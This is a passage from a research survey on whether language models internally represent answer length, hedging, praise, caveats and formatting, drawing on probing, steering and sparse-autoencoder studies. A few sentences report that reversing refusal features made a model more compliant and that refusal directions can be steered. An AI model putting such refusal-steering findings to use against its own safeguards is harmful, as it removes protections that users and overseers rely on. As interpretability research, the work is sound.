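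The probe beat the constant guess in all 20 combinations of model and dataset tested. For Llama on GSM8K, its error was 42.3 tokens, against 58.7 for the constant. On the five natural-language datasets, its error was between 57% and 88% of the constant's. The improvement is moderate, and part of it could come from surface features of the question. A regression that used only the prompt's length and vocabulary achieved about half of the probe's improvement on the same GSM8K questions, with an error of 50.5 tokens.

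Some of the remaining error is unavoidable. Merzouk and colleagues had Llama answer each GSM8K question ten times with the usual random sampling, and an answer's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. A predictor that sees only the prompt cannot do much better than that. Taking 34.8 tokens as the lowest achievable error, the probe achieved 69% of the possible improvement over the constant guess, and the regression on surface features achieved 34%.

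These datasets consist mostly of problems to solve, whereas complaints about verbosity usually concern ordinary chat. Yan, Zhong and Li (2026) tested a similar linear readout on three collections of instructions and conversations as part of *LEAP*, a system for scheduling requests. The readout uses a single late layer at the last token of the prompt. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual length rankings ranged from 0.78 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The readout did not carry over to every kind of prompt. When the kind of request changed sharply in one test, updating the readout with the lengths of completed answers raised the correlation by 64.7%.

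How well a predictor estimates length also depends on how it reads the activations. In *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported errors 29% below the best competing method on their own benchmark. When Yan and colleagues ran the same method on their chat data, its rank correlations were only 0.10 to 0.55. If a predictor fails to read length from activations, that is therefore weak evidence that the activations lack the information.

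Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, using small nonlinear probes on two sets of chat-style prompts. Predicted and actual lengths correlated strongly in four instruction-tuned models and more weakly in the base models, which had learned only to predict text. A probe trained on one set of prompts still ranked lengths well on the other, though less accurately. The gap between tuned and base models suggests that later training strengthens the length estimate, but it could also reflect a difference in the prompts, because only the base models needed worked examples.

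In the same study, Dong and colleagues also probed for "answer confidence", meaning whether the model's eventual answer would be correct. They could read this from nearly every layer, while length was easiest to read in the middle layers. This hints that the two are separate, but the researchers did not test the length probe on confidence or the confidence probe on length. Correctness also differs from hedging, since a wrong answer may contain no hedges.

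### Remaining length, read as the answer unfolds

A model could fix the length at the start, or it could revise its estimate as it writes. To find out, Merzouk and colleagues trained a remaining-length probe, which reads the activations at every token t of the answer and predicts how many tokens are left:

r = T − t

They compared it with a simple countdown, which takes the total-length probe's estimate at the end of the prompt and subtracts one for each token written. If that estimate is 200 tokens, the countdown gives 150 after 50 tokens, whatever the model has written. A probe that beats the countdown must be using information that arose during the answer.

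The table gives the average errors for Llama-3.1-8B, in tokens.

| Dataset | Total length: constant guess | Total length: probe | Remaining length: constant guess | Remaining length: countdown | Remaining length: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 58.7 | 42.3 | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH | 166.3 | 115.3 | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 204.2 | 117.2 | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | 212.2 | 141.7 | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
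| TriviaQA | 57.9 | 44.2 | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |
| Count | 150.2 | 29.7 | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| Countdown | 150.2 | 5.3 | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |

Across the three models, the remaining-length probe beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of the 20 combinations and lost by more than a token in five. So the readable estimate usually improves during the answer.

Much of this accuracy comes from tracking how far the answer has got. In a control on GSM8K, Merzouk and colleagues shuffled the targets within each answer, so that a probe could learn how long the answer was on average but not where each token fell in it. This probe's error was 67.6 tokens, barely below that of the constant guess, while the probe trained on unshuffled targets in the same run had an error of 34.5. The unshuffled probe seems to be much better at telling the middle of an answer from the end than at telling a long answer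 from a short one, and the second ability matters more for studying verbosity.

If length has its own direction, a probe trained on one kind of text should work on another. To test this, Merzouk and colleagues applied each remaining-length probe to the other datasets and checked whether it beat the constant guess. Probes trained on natural language beat it in 29 of 44 cases, but probes trained on the two counting tasks beat it in only 2 of 28. The counting probes failed in all 22 attempts on natural language. The researchers suggest that a counting probe can succeed by finding the requested number in the prompt, which doesn't help on other datasets, while a probe trained on natural language has to find something more general.

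Even the successful transfers were often poor. On Count, Llama's OpenThoughts probe had an error of 100 tokens, compared with 118 for a constant guess and 35 for a probe trained on Count. On GSM8K, the same probe's error was 108, well above the constant guess's 70. These results are consistent with a length direction that is partly shared across tasks and partly, to a considerable degree, specific to each one.

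The probe's estimate of remaining length also tends to rise when a model starts rechecking its work. Reasoning models often write "Wait" at that point. Llama never did so on the GSM8K test questions, so Merzouk and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, which wrote the word 55 times in 45 answers. The predicted remaining length rose by an average of 73 at those tokens, compared with a fall of 0.7 at comparable positions in other answers. It rose at 95% of the occurrences of "Wait", and no other token among nearly 8,000 types had a larger average increase.

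The probe may have learned to raise its estimate whenever "Wait" appears, because in the training data that word tends to come when much of the answer is left. The comparison did not control for this, so the rise doesn't establish that the model represented how much work remained. All 55 occurrences were also in answers on which the probe was already inaccurate. In one that the researchers chose as an illustration, the estimate rose from 71 to 277 tokens when about 800 remained.

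### Words written so far and words requested

Several studies of "length representations" measured something other than the length of the coming answer. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, trained small neural networks to predict how many tokens a model had already written in a sentence-summarization task. The models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Networks given the second layer's attention output explained at least 94% of the variance in nearly every case. This is strong evidence that models track their position, but a model can do that without estimating where it will stop.

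In *LARFT*, a paper on training models to write a requested number of words, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B for both kinds of information. At the last token of an answer, a linear probe could read the answer's length from layer 2 onwards. At the first token, where the probe had to predict the length, it failed in the early layers and worked only from around layer 10. This agrees with Moon and colleagues about position, and with Merzouk and colleagues, who tested Qwen3-4B layer by layer and found that most of the information about remaining length builds up in the middle of the network. The count of past words and the forecast of future ones are therefore probably separate quantities.

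The *LARFT* forecast is the weakest of the prompt-end results. It rests on 100 prompts, all from a benchmark in which the user asks for a specific number of words between 128 and 512. The probe may be picking up the requested number from the prompt, as a counting probe can pick up the target from "Count from 0 to 200".

Work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) has the same limitation. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) compared the SAE features active in Gemma-2-9B with and without an instruction such as "Answer with exactly 3 sentences". Two features, numbered 9214 and 2967, were among the five most active whenever the instruction was present. The text describes both as absent without the instruction, but the table ranks 9214 ninth in that condition, so only 2967 is new to the top ten. Both features appeared whether the limit was one, two or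 three sentences, so they seem to mark the presence of a limit rather than its size.

Steering with these features added little to the effect of the instruction. In one set of prompts asking for exactly one sentence, Gemma wrote one sentence 72% of the time with the instruction alone, 72% with feature 2967 added and 70% with feature 9214. The largest gain for either feature was nine points, on a test where each prompt counted for about two points. Xie also compared SAE features with steering vectors built from the average change in activations that an instruction caused. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.44 to 0.50 for instructions about capital letters or JSON formatting, but 0.10 for sentence limits, so the single feature captured only a small part of what the length instruction changed.

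### What models report about their own length

Even if a model represents how long its answer will be, it may not be able to report it. Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of tokens in their answer before writing it, then compared the estimates with the lengths of answers the same models had written without that request. Base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, even after the researchers gave them examples. Instruction-tuned models did slightly better, but most still did far worse than the probes.

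The gap shows that information can be readable from activations even when the model can't report it. But the gap probably overstates this difference, because the probes were trained on correct lengths in tokens, a unit that seldom comes up in ordinary writing, and asking the model for an estimate could itself change the length of its answer.

Zhang, Du and colleagues also found a gap between measuring length and controlling it. They trained four models to count the words in their own finished answers, then tested whether the models had become better at writing to a requested length. The training made little difference. On a scale of 0 to 100, one model's score rose from 46.0 to 46.8 and another's fell from 40.9 to 40.7. A model can evidently contain a readable length signal that doesn't control how long its answers are. Counting practice helped only when the researchers also rewarded answers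 of the right length. Models that practised counting before being trained on this reward scored 3.9 points higher on average than models trained on the reward alone.

### Changing the length by steering

Merzouk and colleagues added their remaining-length direction to Llama-3.1-8B's activations at every token while it answered the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, trying three layers and several strengths. At layer 24, answer length changed smoothly with strength. Within the usable range, the strongest steering towards short answers reduced each answer to an average of 65% of its normal length, and the strongest steering towards long answers increased it to an average of 121%. Average length ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without steering. The answers remained fairly likely under the unsteered model, and at most 2.1% reached the 1,024-token cap.

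Steering worked badly at the other two layers. At layer 8, a mild push towards longer answers made them shorter. At layer 16, the same push made 67% of answers reach the length cap. Merzouk and colleagues chose layer 24 and its range of strengths after seeing these results, so the smooth curve is a best case. They also did not steer with random directions for comparison or check whether the steered answers were still correct. Chance is unlikely to explain the results, because opposite pushes had opposite effects, but the experiment covers only one model and one dataset.

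Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, built their vector differently, from pairs of verbose and terse texts for the same prompts. They tested it on step-by-step reasoning in four models and took the median length of the answers that ended properly. Lengthening worked gradually at first. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the median rose from 203 to 258 tokens. At higher strengths the answers ran on towards the cap of 2,048 tokens and then failed altogether. Shortening had a much narrower range:

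| Model | Most shortening before collapse |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 30% |
| Mistral-7B | about 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 15% |
| Gemma-2-9B | about 12% |

Beyond these points the models stopped immediately and produced empty answers. The same pattern held when the researchers compressed the models' weights to 8 or 4 bits, so it is less likely to be a numerical accident. Each point on the curves comes from only about ten prompts, so the percentages are rough.

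A vector built from verbose and terse texts may mix separate components, and a probe trained on token counts may find a different direction. The two studies overlap at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, where a mild push along Merzouk and colleagues' direction shortened answers by 29%, close to the limit that Bhandari and Wade found there. But neither study measured the angle between the two directions, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

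*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe on the question alone can predict how many reasoning tokens a model will write, and that strengthening or weakening a particular direction changes that number. The direction may work by altering the score of the marker that ends the reasoning, which would make the model more or less likely to stop. Most of the experiments used models from the Qwen family, and results for written-out reasoning may not apply to the answer the user sees.

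The failures at the extremes fit this explanation. If steering makes the stop marker very unlikely, the answer runs until it reaches the length cap, and if it makes the marker very likely, the answer is empty. A direction of this kind would let the model continue with whatever usually comes next, without favouring caveats over lists. Near the end of an answer, that might be a summary or an offer of more help. Lengthening an answer would then add several components together even if the model represented each of them separately.

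Moon and colleagues intervened on individual units in Llama-2-13B. They ranked the 5,120 units in the second layer's attention output by how well each tracked the current generation step. The best unit explained 11% of the variance when the prompt set no length, and 38% when the prompt gave the lengths of both the source sentence and the desired summary. They then multiplied the activity of the top units by fixed factors. Negative factors made summaries longer and positive ones made them shorter, while scaling the lowest-ranked units had almost no effect.

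That comparison with low-ranked units is a useful control that the other two steering studies lack. But the effect was fragile. Without the detailed length prompt, positive factors did not shorten the summaries. The method also failed in newer models that use grouped-query attention, where parts of the attention mechanism share computations, unless the researchers first fine-tuned them on summarization. Most current open models use that design or something like it.

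### Necessary length or padding?

This evidence is about length rather than verbosity. A probe could predict length well from the model's representation of how much work the task involves, without detecting any tendency to pad.

As in Borisov and colleagues' YapScore, let L be the length of an answer and B that of a brief but sufficient one, and call the excess V. Suppose that B varies between questions with a standard deviation of 100 words, that V varies with a standard deviation of 30, and that the two are independent. A probe that reads B perfectly and V not at all would then have a correlation with L of

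100 / √(100² + 30²) ≈ 0.96

So a probe could match even the best correlations in the *LEAP* tests without carrying any information about verbosity. This is most likely on datasets such as GSM8K and MATH, where harder problems need more steps. Dong and colleagues could also predict the number of reasoning steps from the prompt, but that number is much the same as the amount of work a problem requires.

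TriviaQA gives the best hint that the probe detects more than the length a question requires. A trivia question usually needs only a few words in reply, so most of the variation in length must be excess. Merzouk and colleagues' total-length probe still had a lower error than the constant guess, at 44.2 tokens against 57.9 in Llama and 110.8 against 160.6 in Olmo. The probe must have picked up some of what makes a model write at length about one trivia question and briefly about another. That could be a tendency to elaborate, but it could also be the model's uncertainty or the number of facts in the question. The system prompt also described the assistant as solving problems "step by step", which encourages explanation.

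Researchers could test this directly by training a probe to predict the excess, L minus B, from the activations. Borisov and colleagues' benchmark already supplies B for each prompt. Researchers could also compare answers to the same question. Llama's ten answers to one GSM8K question differed in length although the required work was the same. The total-length probe cannot predict those differences because it reads activations at the end of the prompt, which are identical each time, but the remaining-length probe could be tested on them early in each answer.

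Steering holds the question constant, so the words it adds go beyond what the model would otherwise have written, though they may still be useful reasoning. Bhandari and Wade estimated that moderate lengthening lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.6 percentage points for Qwen and 2.1 points for Gemma. This suggests that much of the added text was unnecessary, although Qwen already solved about 91% of the problems and had little room to improve.

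None of these experiments sorted the added words by type. Merzouk and colleagues counted tokens, as did Bhandari and Wade, and Xie checked the number of sentences. An answer that grew by 20% could have gained extra arithmetic, a repeat of the question, a warning or a closing offer, and the measurements would have been the same. The probing results of Dong and colleagues and of Zhang, Du and colleagues also concern only answer length.

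Moon and colleagues came closest to describing what the extra words contained. They had people rate the summaries for conciseness and informativeness, and noticed in a few examples that the longer versions included redundant information from the source. For a sentence reporting that an Armenian footballer might miss a match against Russia, the unsteered summary had 7 words. After the researchers multiplied the top ten units by −10, it had 19, and most of the new words were about who had told reporters the news and when. This counts as elaboration in this report, but a model summarizing a single sentence has little opportunity to add a safety caveat, a list or an offer of further help.

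## Do hedges, caveats, restated questions and filler have their own internal directions?

Researchers have to look for each component separately, because an estimate of answer length doesn't distinguish between kinds of extra material. They have studied hedging most, and there is good evidence for a direction that controls expressed doubt. There is also good evidence for a separate direction that controls praise of the user. The evidence on caveats is indirect, and there is hardly any on restated questions or closing offers.

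### A direction for expressed doubt

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, by Ziwei Ji and colleagues, defines expressed doubt from the listener's side. If a model answers question C with the words U, which put forward a claim P, its verbal uncertainty is

VU = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

where Pr is the probability a listener would give the claim after reading the answer. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" scores higher than "Bournemouth". In practice a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, read several answers to each question and estimated how decisive they were.

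The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B short factual questions from three datasets (TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA). They prompted the models to answer in at most one sentence and to hedge if unsure. The direction is the difference in average activations at the question's last token between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring questions. The model has not started its answer by then, so the direction cannot simply reflect the presence of "maybe" in the answer. However, the two groups contain different questions, so the direction may partly reflect how obscure a question is.

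The directions from the three datasets were highly similar from the middle layers onwards in all three models, though the paper only plots the cosines and doesn't give their values. Adding the direction during generation increased expressed doubt on every dataset, and subtracting it reduced doubt. The effect was weaker in Qwen, whose activations are larger, so a vector of fixed length changes them less.

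Ji and colleagues used this to reduce hallucinations, false answers that a model presents as fact. When a detector flagged a likely hallucination, they steered the model towards doubt by an amount that depended on the gap between its uncertainty and the doubt it expressed. The table gives the results as percentages of questions, averaged over the three datasets.

| Model | Confident false answers | All false answers | Declined to answer | Correct answers |
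|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 29.7 → 27.0 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

Confident false answers fell by about 30% in relative terms, with a small loss of correct ones. But much of the improvement came from questions that no longer got an answer. In Mistral, 6.3% of questions got a false answer that was now hedged, while the share the model declined to answer rose by 13.4 percentage points.

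The way the researchers built the direction probably explains this. Their "uncertain" group consisted of questions that scored at least 0.9. The scoring guide gives only 0.4 to an answer that begins "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" and 1 to a reply that gives no answer, so the group must contain many replies that declined to answer. The direction seems to run from plain answers to "I don't know", with hedged answers in between.

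Part of the reduction also occurred with random vectors of matching strength. On TriviaQA, random vectors cut Llama-3.1-8B's confident false answers from 23.3% to 20.1%, and the doubt direction cut them to 19.0%. The difference was much larger on NQ-Open, where random vectors cut the rate from 40.2% to 35.2% and the doubt direction cut it to 26.2%. A doubt direction built from TriviaQA alone also reached 26.2% on NQ-Open, which is good evidence that it carries over between datasets.

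Ji and colleagues did not measure answer length, and their one-sentence limit left little room for padding, but one of their examples may point to a shared factor. Asked which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East, the unsteered model answered in 7 words. Mild steering towards doubt produced 39 words, which hedged, repeated the premise of the question and added that the Harlem River is sometimes considered a strait. Stronger steering produced 28 words, and the strongest produced a 12-word statement that the model could not verify the name. Steering towards doubt thus first added restatement and elaboration as well as hedging, then shortened the response as the model stopped offering an answer. A shared factor would produce this pattern, but this is a single hand-picked example. An easy check would be to count hedges, restatements and elaborations across all the steered answers.

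### Expressed doubt and actual uncertainty

A model can hedge about something it knows, or state a guess as fact. To measure actual uncertainty, Ji and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and computed the entropy

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of group k. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten equally likely answers with different meanings give ln 10, or about 2.3.

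In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between this measure and expressed doubt was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. The PopQA figure exaggerates the mismatch. If a model replies ten times that it doesn't know, the entropy is zero because the replies all mean the same thing, yet the expressed doubt is at its maximum. Such consistent non-answers made up 31% of the PopQA sample but only 1.4% of the TriviaQA sample.

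Work on stated confidence also finds a gap between what a model's activations contain and what the model reports. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the direction for a model's stated confidence is almost at right angles to the direction for its actual accuracy, with a cosine below 0.04. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used Gemma 3 27B's activations just before the answer to predict both the model's stated confidence and a separate, calibrated measure of its confidence. The activations explained 27 percentage points more of the variance in stated confidence than the calibrated measure did, and 45 points more of the variance in the calibrated measure than stated confidence did.

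Stated confidence also differs from hedging. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studied models that rate their confidence after answering, and checked that none of the answers, mostly a few tokens long, contained words such as "maybe" or "probably", so the study's steering vectors cannot have been picking up hedging words in the answers. Doubt can be present in a model's activations and show up in its confidence rating without lengthening the answer.

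Choosing the right words for uncertainty seems to be a separate difficulty. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions and asked them to choose among seven phrases, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". The models usually made the same choice when given the same input, but their choices often did not follow the actual order of uncertainty. Supplying the exact summary statistics did not fix this. The study looked at the models' text and asked them to describe uncertainty in another system's predictions, so it only hints at why a model's hedges might not match its own uncertainty.

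### One kind of doubt or several?

Ji and colleagues call their finding a single linear feature. As evidence, they rebuilt the direction twice, once from their list of subjective hedges and once from their list of universal ones, using a different model to compare answers with the lists. From the middle layers onwards, the two directions were close to each other and to the original, so the model may treat "I don't know" and "nobody knows" much alike. The test is not very sensitive, though, because both lists include "I'm not aware of any definitive answer", and a reply that resembles one list will often resemble the other.

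*U-Space* (2026) instead divides uncertainty into four categories by source, gives each its own direction, and steers along one at a time. Steering along the ambiguity direction during reasoning reduced the model's confidence in the targeted passage. The model could still have a single hedging direction, because several sources of doubt could lead to the same tendency to express doubt.

Assertiveness, the opposite of hedging, may also have separate parts, though the evidence is weaker. Tsujimura and Tagade (2025), in *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to predict human ratings of a text's assertiveness. The activations for highly assertive texts fell into an emotional cluster and a logical one. Removing the emotional direction worsened predictions broadly, while removing the logical one mainly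 affected predictions for logical texts. Only 25 of the 645 texts counted as highly assertive, and the labels came from ChatGPT summaries. The experiment also tested how a model processes assertive writing, which may differ from how it produces it.

### Features that appear with chat training

If developers' training creates the habit of adding warnings, the trained model might contain features that its base version lacks. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, looked for such features in Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of two models at once. It produces one list of feature strengths fⱼ for a token but keeps a separate direction dⱼ for each model:

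base activation ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + constants

chat activation ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + constants

A feature that only the chat model uses should have a base direction of length zero. The researchers express this as

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖)]

which is 1 for a feature found only in the chat model and 0.5 for one that both models use equally. They counted features above 0.9 as chat-only.

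The older training method adds a penalty of fⱼ(‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖), which creates false chat-only features in two ways. If the base model uses a concept only weakly, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the concept's base-model direction to zero. Training can also split one shared concept into a feature for the chat model and one or more for the base model, because separate features can have the same total penalty as a shared one.

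To detect the false features, Minder and colleagues found the multiple of each chat direction that best fitted each model's activations. They counted a feature as false if the base model's multiple was more than 0.6 times the chat model's. By this test, 2,132 (67%) of the 3,176 chat-only features from the older method were false. A newer method, BatchTopK, keeps only the most active features in each batch of text and does not penalize the length of directions. It found 134 chat-only features, one of which was false.

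The new features matter most at the start of an answer. Minder and colleagues ranked 3,176 features by how specific they were to chat. They added each half of the ranking to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's own. Over tokens 2 to 10 of the answer, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. Praise, a restated question or the first words of a refusal would normally appear in those tokens.

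The researchers describe 15 interpretable features from the newer crosscoder, most of which respond to the user's message. Four concern harmful or sensitive requests, and a fifth activates after the model refuses. Two respond when the user states something false. Others respond to jokes, missing information, and requests for a summary or a rewrite. The table shows how strongly four of the features responded to contrasting prompts.

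| What the feature detects | Strong response | Weak or no response |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for detail | A detailed apple cake recipe (82.2) | A one-sentence apple cake recipe (0) |
| Personal questions | When were you scared? (57.1) | When are people scared? (15.7) |
| Information the model cannot access | The current gold price (52.4) | What determines the gold price (0) |
| Stereotypes | Dislike of French people (47.9) | How to build a bomb (0) |

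Another feature measures the length the user asks for, and responds most strongly to a request for a paragraph. None of the 15 represents a hedge, a disclaimer, praise or a closing offer. The rewriting feature responds when the user wants a text rephrased, which is different from restating the user's question.

Gemma may still have such features. The 15 are a selection, and the base model may already represent hedges and disclaimers, since both are common in ordinary web text. A search for features new to the chat model would then miss them, even if chat training made the model use them far more often. One feature from the older crosscoder comes closer to a trigger for hedged answers. It responds to topics that call for a balanced reply, such as the model's opinion of war (29.2), but not to its opinion of flowers (0). The base model shares this feature to a considerable degree.

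### Is a caveat a mild form of refusal?

A model could use the same set of features to refuse a request and to add a caveat to an answer, since both may start from the judgment that a request carries some risk. None of the sources in this section tests this directly, but a small steering experiment by Minder and colleagues comes close.

They asked the chat model how to make cheese and strengthened one refusal feature at a time while it read the question. With the feature for harmful instructions, the model began by declining, mentioned safety precautions, and then gave general information about the process. With the feature for stereotypes, at five times the strength, it warned that stereotypes are harmful and then moved on to the cheese. (The paper's summary table swaps the labels of this feature and another, but the example prompts settle which is which.)

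Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can recover from the intervention. It could equally mean that a refusal feature too weak to stop an answer produces a caveat instead. The result comes from one prompt in a small model, and it covers only half of the evidence needed to show that a direction controls a behaviour. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), adding the direction should produce the behaviour and removing it should suppress the behaviour. For caveats, the missing half would be to remove the refusal features while the model answers harmless medical or legal questions, and count the warnings that remain.

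*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that several refusal features seemed to represent caution or a need for approval, and that reversing them made the model more compliant. This is a hint that warnings and refusals may share features, since one would expect both to involve caution. However, the feature descriptions came from an automated labelling method, and the experiments measured compliance, not warnings.

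*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusal directions built from 11 kinds of prompt in Gemma-2-9B. The directions differed geometrically, but steering along any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused. The wording of the refusals varied more. Directions built from prompts that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it isn't human, while those from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion. Refusal therefore looks like a shared factor with variations. One of those variations, the statement that the model is only an AI, is also a common disclaimer in ordinary answers.

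*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used an SAE with 32,768 features to break a refusal direction into parts. Only one of those features produces the opening word, "As" or its Chinese equivalent, and that feature carries the causal effect. If the word begins a phrase like "As an AI", the same feature might also begin answers that go on to help. This would be worth testing, because it would mean that some caveats and refusals are linked by a stock opening phrase rather than by an assessment of risk.

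### Restatement, filler and elaboration

None of these studies isolates a direction or feature for restating the user's question. The Manhattan example shows restatement appearing as a side effect, but it doesn't show whether the model represents restatement separately. A researcher could fairly easily build a vector for restatement from pairs of answers that differ only in whether the first sentence repeats the question or gives new information of the same length.

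The main evidence for filler is the separate direction for praise that Vennemeyer and colleagues found. To check that it didn't just detect positive adjectives, they varied the sentence structure and vocabulary of the praise and included neutral expressions that look like praise, such as "perfectly adequate". A probe could detect praise by layer 8 of Qwen3-30B, well before a probe could tell false agreement from true agreement.

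The separation also appeared in harder tests, though these covered agreement better than praise. On a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, steering towards either kind of agreement did not change the rate of praise. On questions about common misconceptions, the praise vector had no measurable effect on agreement. Praise was easier to steer selectively in some models than in others. Steering changed it by at least three percentage points, and at least three times as much as any other behaviour, at 63% of the layers in Llama-3.1-8B but only 11% in Qwen3-4B. The praise examples were all synthetic. Some, such as "That was such an insightful question", resemble the usual opening of a padded answer, but the study did not cover closing offers or other stock phrases.

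Elaboration is harder to isolate because a more detailed text is normally also longer. Gemma's feature for requests for detail represents an instruction, so it is not necessarily active when the model elaborates unprompted. Bhandari and Wade's verbose-minus-terse vector does not isolate elaboration either.

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a more specific link in Qwen3-8B, between explanation and confidence. They built their direction from 300 synthetic conversations in which a model must guess a hidden rule for rewriting a paragraph, such as including a dash, and is told only whether each attempt was right. Using the first paragraph written after the model had discovered the rule, they subtracted the average activation before the token that satisfied the rule from the average after it. The result, which they call the value axis, should show whether the model's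 current approach is working. It separated the tokens before that point from those after it almost perfectly for 25 rules not used to build it.

Steering towards low value made Qwen less likely to say that a partial solution to a mathematics problem would prove correct, and more likely to change its approach halfway through. On 225 programming problems, Qwen wrote longer code under this steering, with rambling comments explaining its thinking. Steering towards high value reduced the comments and the number of lines.

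Jiang and colleagues found the same connection in copies of the model that they trained with DPO to prefer an arbitrary word. The training raised that word's position on the value axis. When they asked 20 of these models to use the preferred word in function and variable names, the models wrote shorter code with fewer comments. Control words had no such effect, and models trained to avoid a word wrote more when they had to use it.

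A low estimate of success is therefore a plausible shared factor, since it increases both doubt and explanation. It would also fit Zhang, Das and Zhang's finding that models write longer replies when uncertain. But a "no" to a question about correctness is not a hedge, and comments in code are only one form of elaboration. Jiang and colleagues did not count warnings, repeated questions or closing offers.

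### Which components have researchers compared in the same model?

The clearest comparisons so far are these:

| Comparison | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing uncertainty and thoroughness | Gemma-3-4B | Steering thoroughness increased disclosure, but steering disclosure reduced thoroughness |
| Stated confidence and explanation in code | Qwen3-8B | One direction lowered confidence and added explanation |
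| Hedging and declining to answer | Three 7–8B models and Llama-3.1-70B | One direction increased both |
| Praise and agreement | Qwen3-30B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B | Largely separate |

The Gemma result comes from the table of side effects that Ong, Sim and colleagues measured. Agreement and declining to answer are not components of verbosity, so of the 15 pairs among the six components, only hedging and elaboration has much evidence. That evidence is mixed, and it comes from different models and different measures of doubt.

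None of these studies compares safety caveats with hedges inside one model, or restatement with any other component. Hedging and praise would be the easiest pair to add, because researchers have already built a direction for each in Llama-3.1-8B. Ji and colleagues read the hedging direction at the end of the question, while Vennemeyer and colleagues read the praise direction at the end of a sentence. A fair comparison would have to rebuild both at the same position before measuring the angle between them and steering with each.

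## Is heavy formatting one habit or several?

Formatting is missing from all of these comparisons, although it is the easiest component to count. A script can find bold type or a table by searching for the characters that produce it, so nobody has to judge the text. A model could have a separate habit for each kind of formatting or one general habit of formatting heavily.

The most detailed evidence comes from the research behind *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) by Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally. When Goodfire's researchers tried to stop preference training from increasing one kind of formatting, they usually held back the other kinds too. This is consistent with a shared factor behind formatting, but it could also happen because the different kinds occur together in the training data.

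### Predicting the effects of preference training

The researchers trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B in two stages, using data from Dolci, a collection that the research institute Ai2 built for its Olmo 3 models. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million example answers, and the second was DPO on 259,922 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. Ai2 (2026) publishes every chosen and rejected answer, so researchers can trace a change in a model back to individual pairs. Most of the preferences came from heuristics and automated judging, so they reflect human taste only indirectly.

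Before running DPO, the researchers used the pairs to predict what it would change. They trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on the fine-tuned model's activations, then grouped features that tend to be active in the same texts into 814 clusters. Grouping reduced the risk of mistaking one behaviour for many narrow ones. They also sorted the pairs into 512 topics by the features active in either answer, ignoring which answer was chosen. Sorting by the difference between the answers would have made the later test circular.

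Each pair then received a score for each cluster:

u = average over the cluster's features of (C − R)

Here C is 1 if a feature is active on more than 1% of the chosen answer's tokens and 0 if not, and R is defined the same way for the rejected answer. In a cluster of 20 features, a score of 0.25 means five more features passed the threshold in the chosen answer than in the rejected one.

If chosen answers are longer, they may activate more features for that reason alone. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the average score on all other topics:

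Δ = (average u within a topic) − (average u outside it)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a cluster for bold type averages 0.25 on travel questions and 0.10 elsewhere, and the 0.10 is due to length. The difference, Δ, is then 0.15, and only that amount counts as specific to travel.

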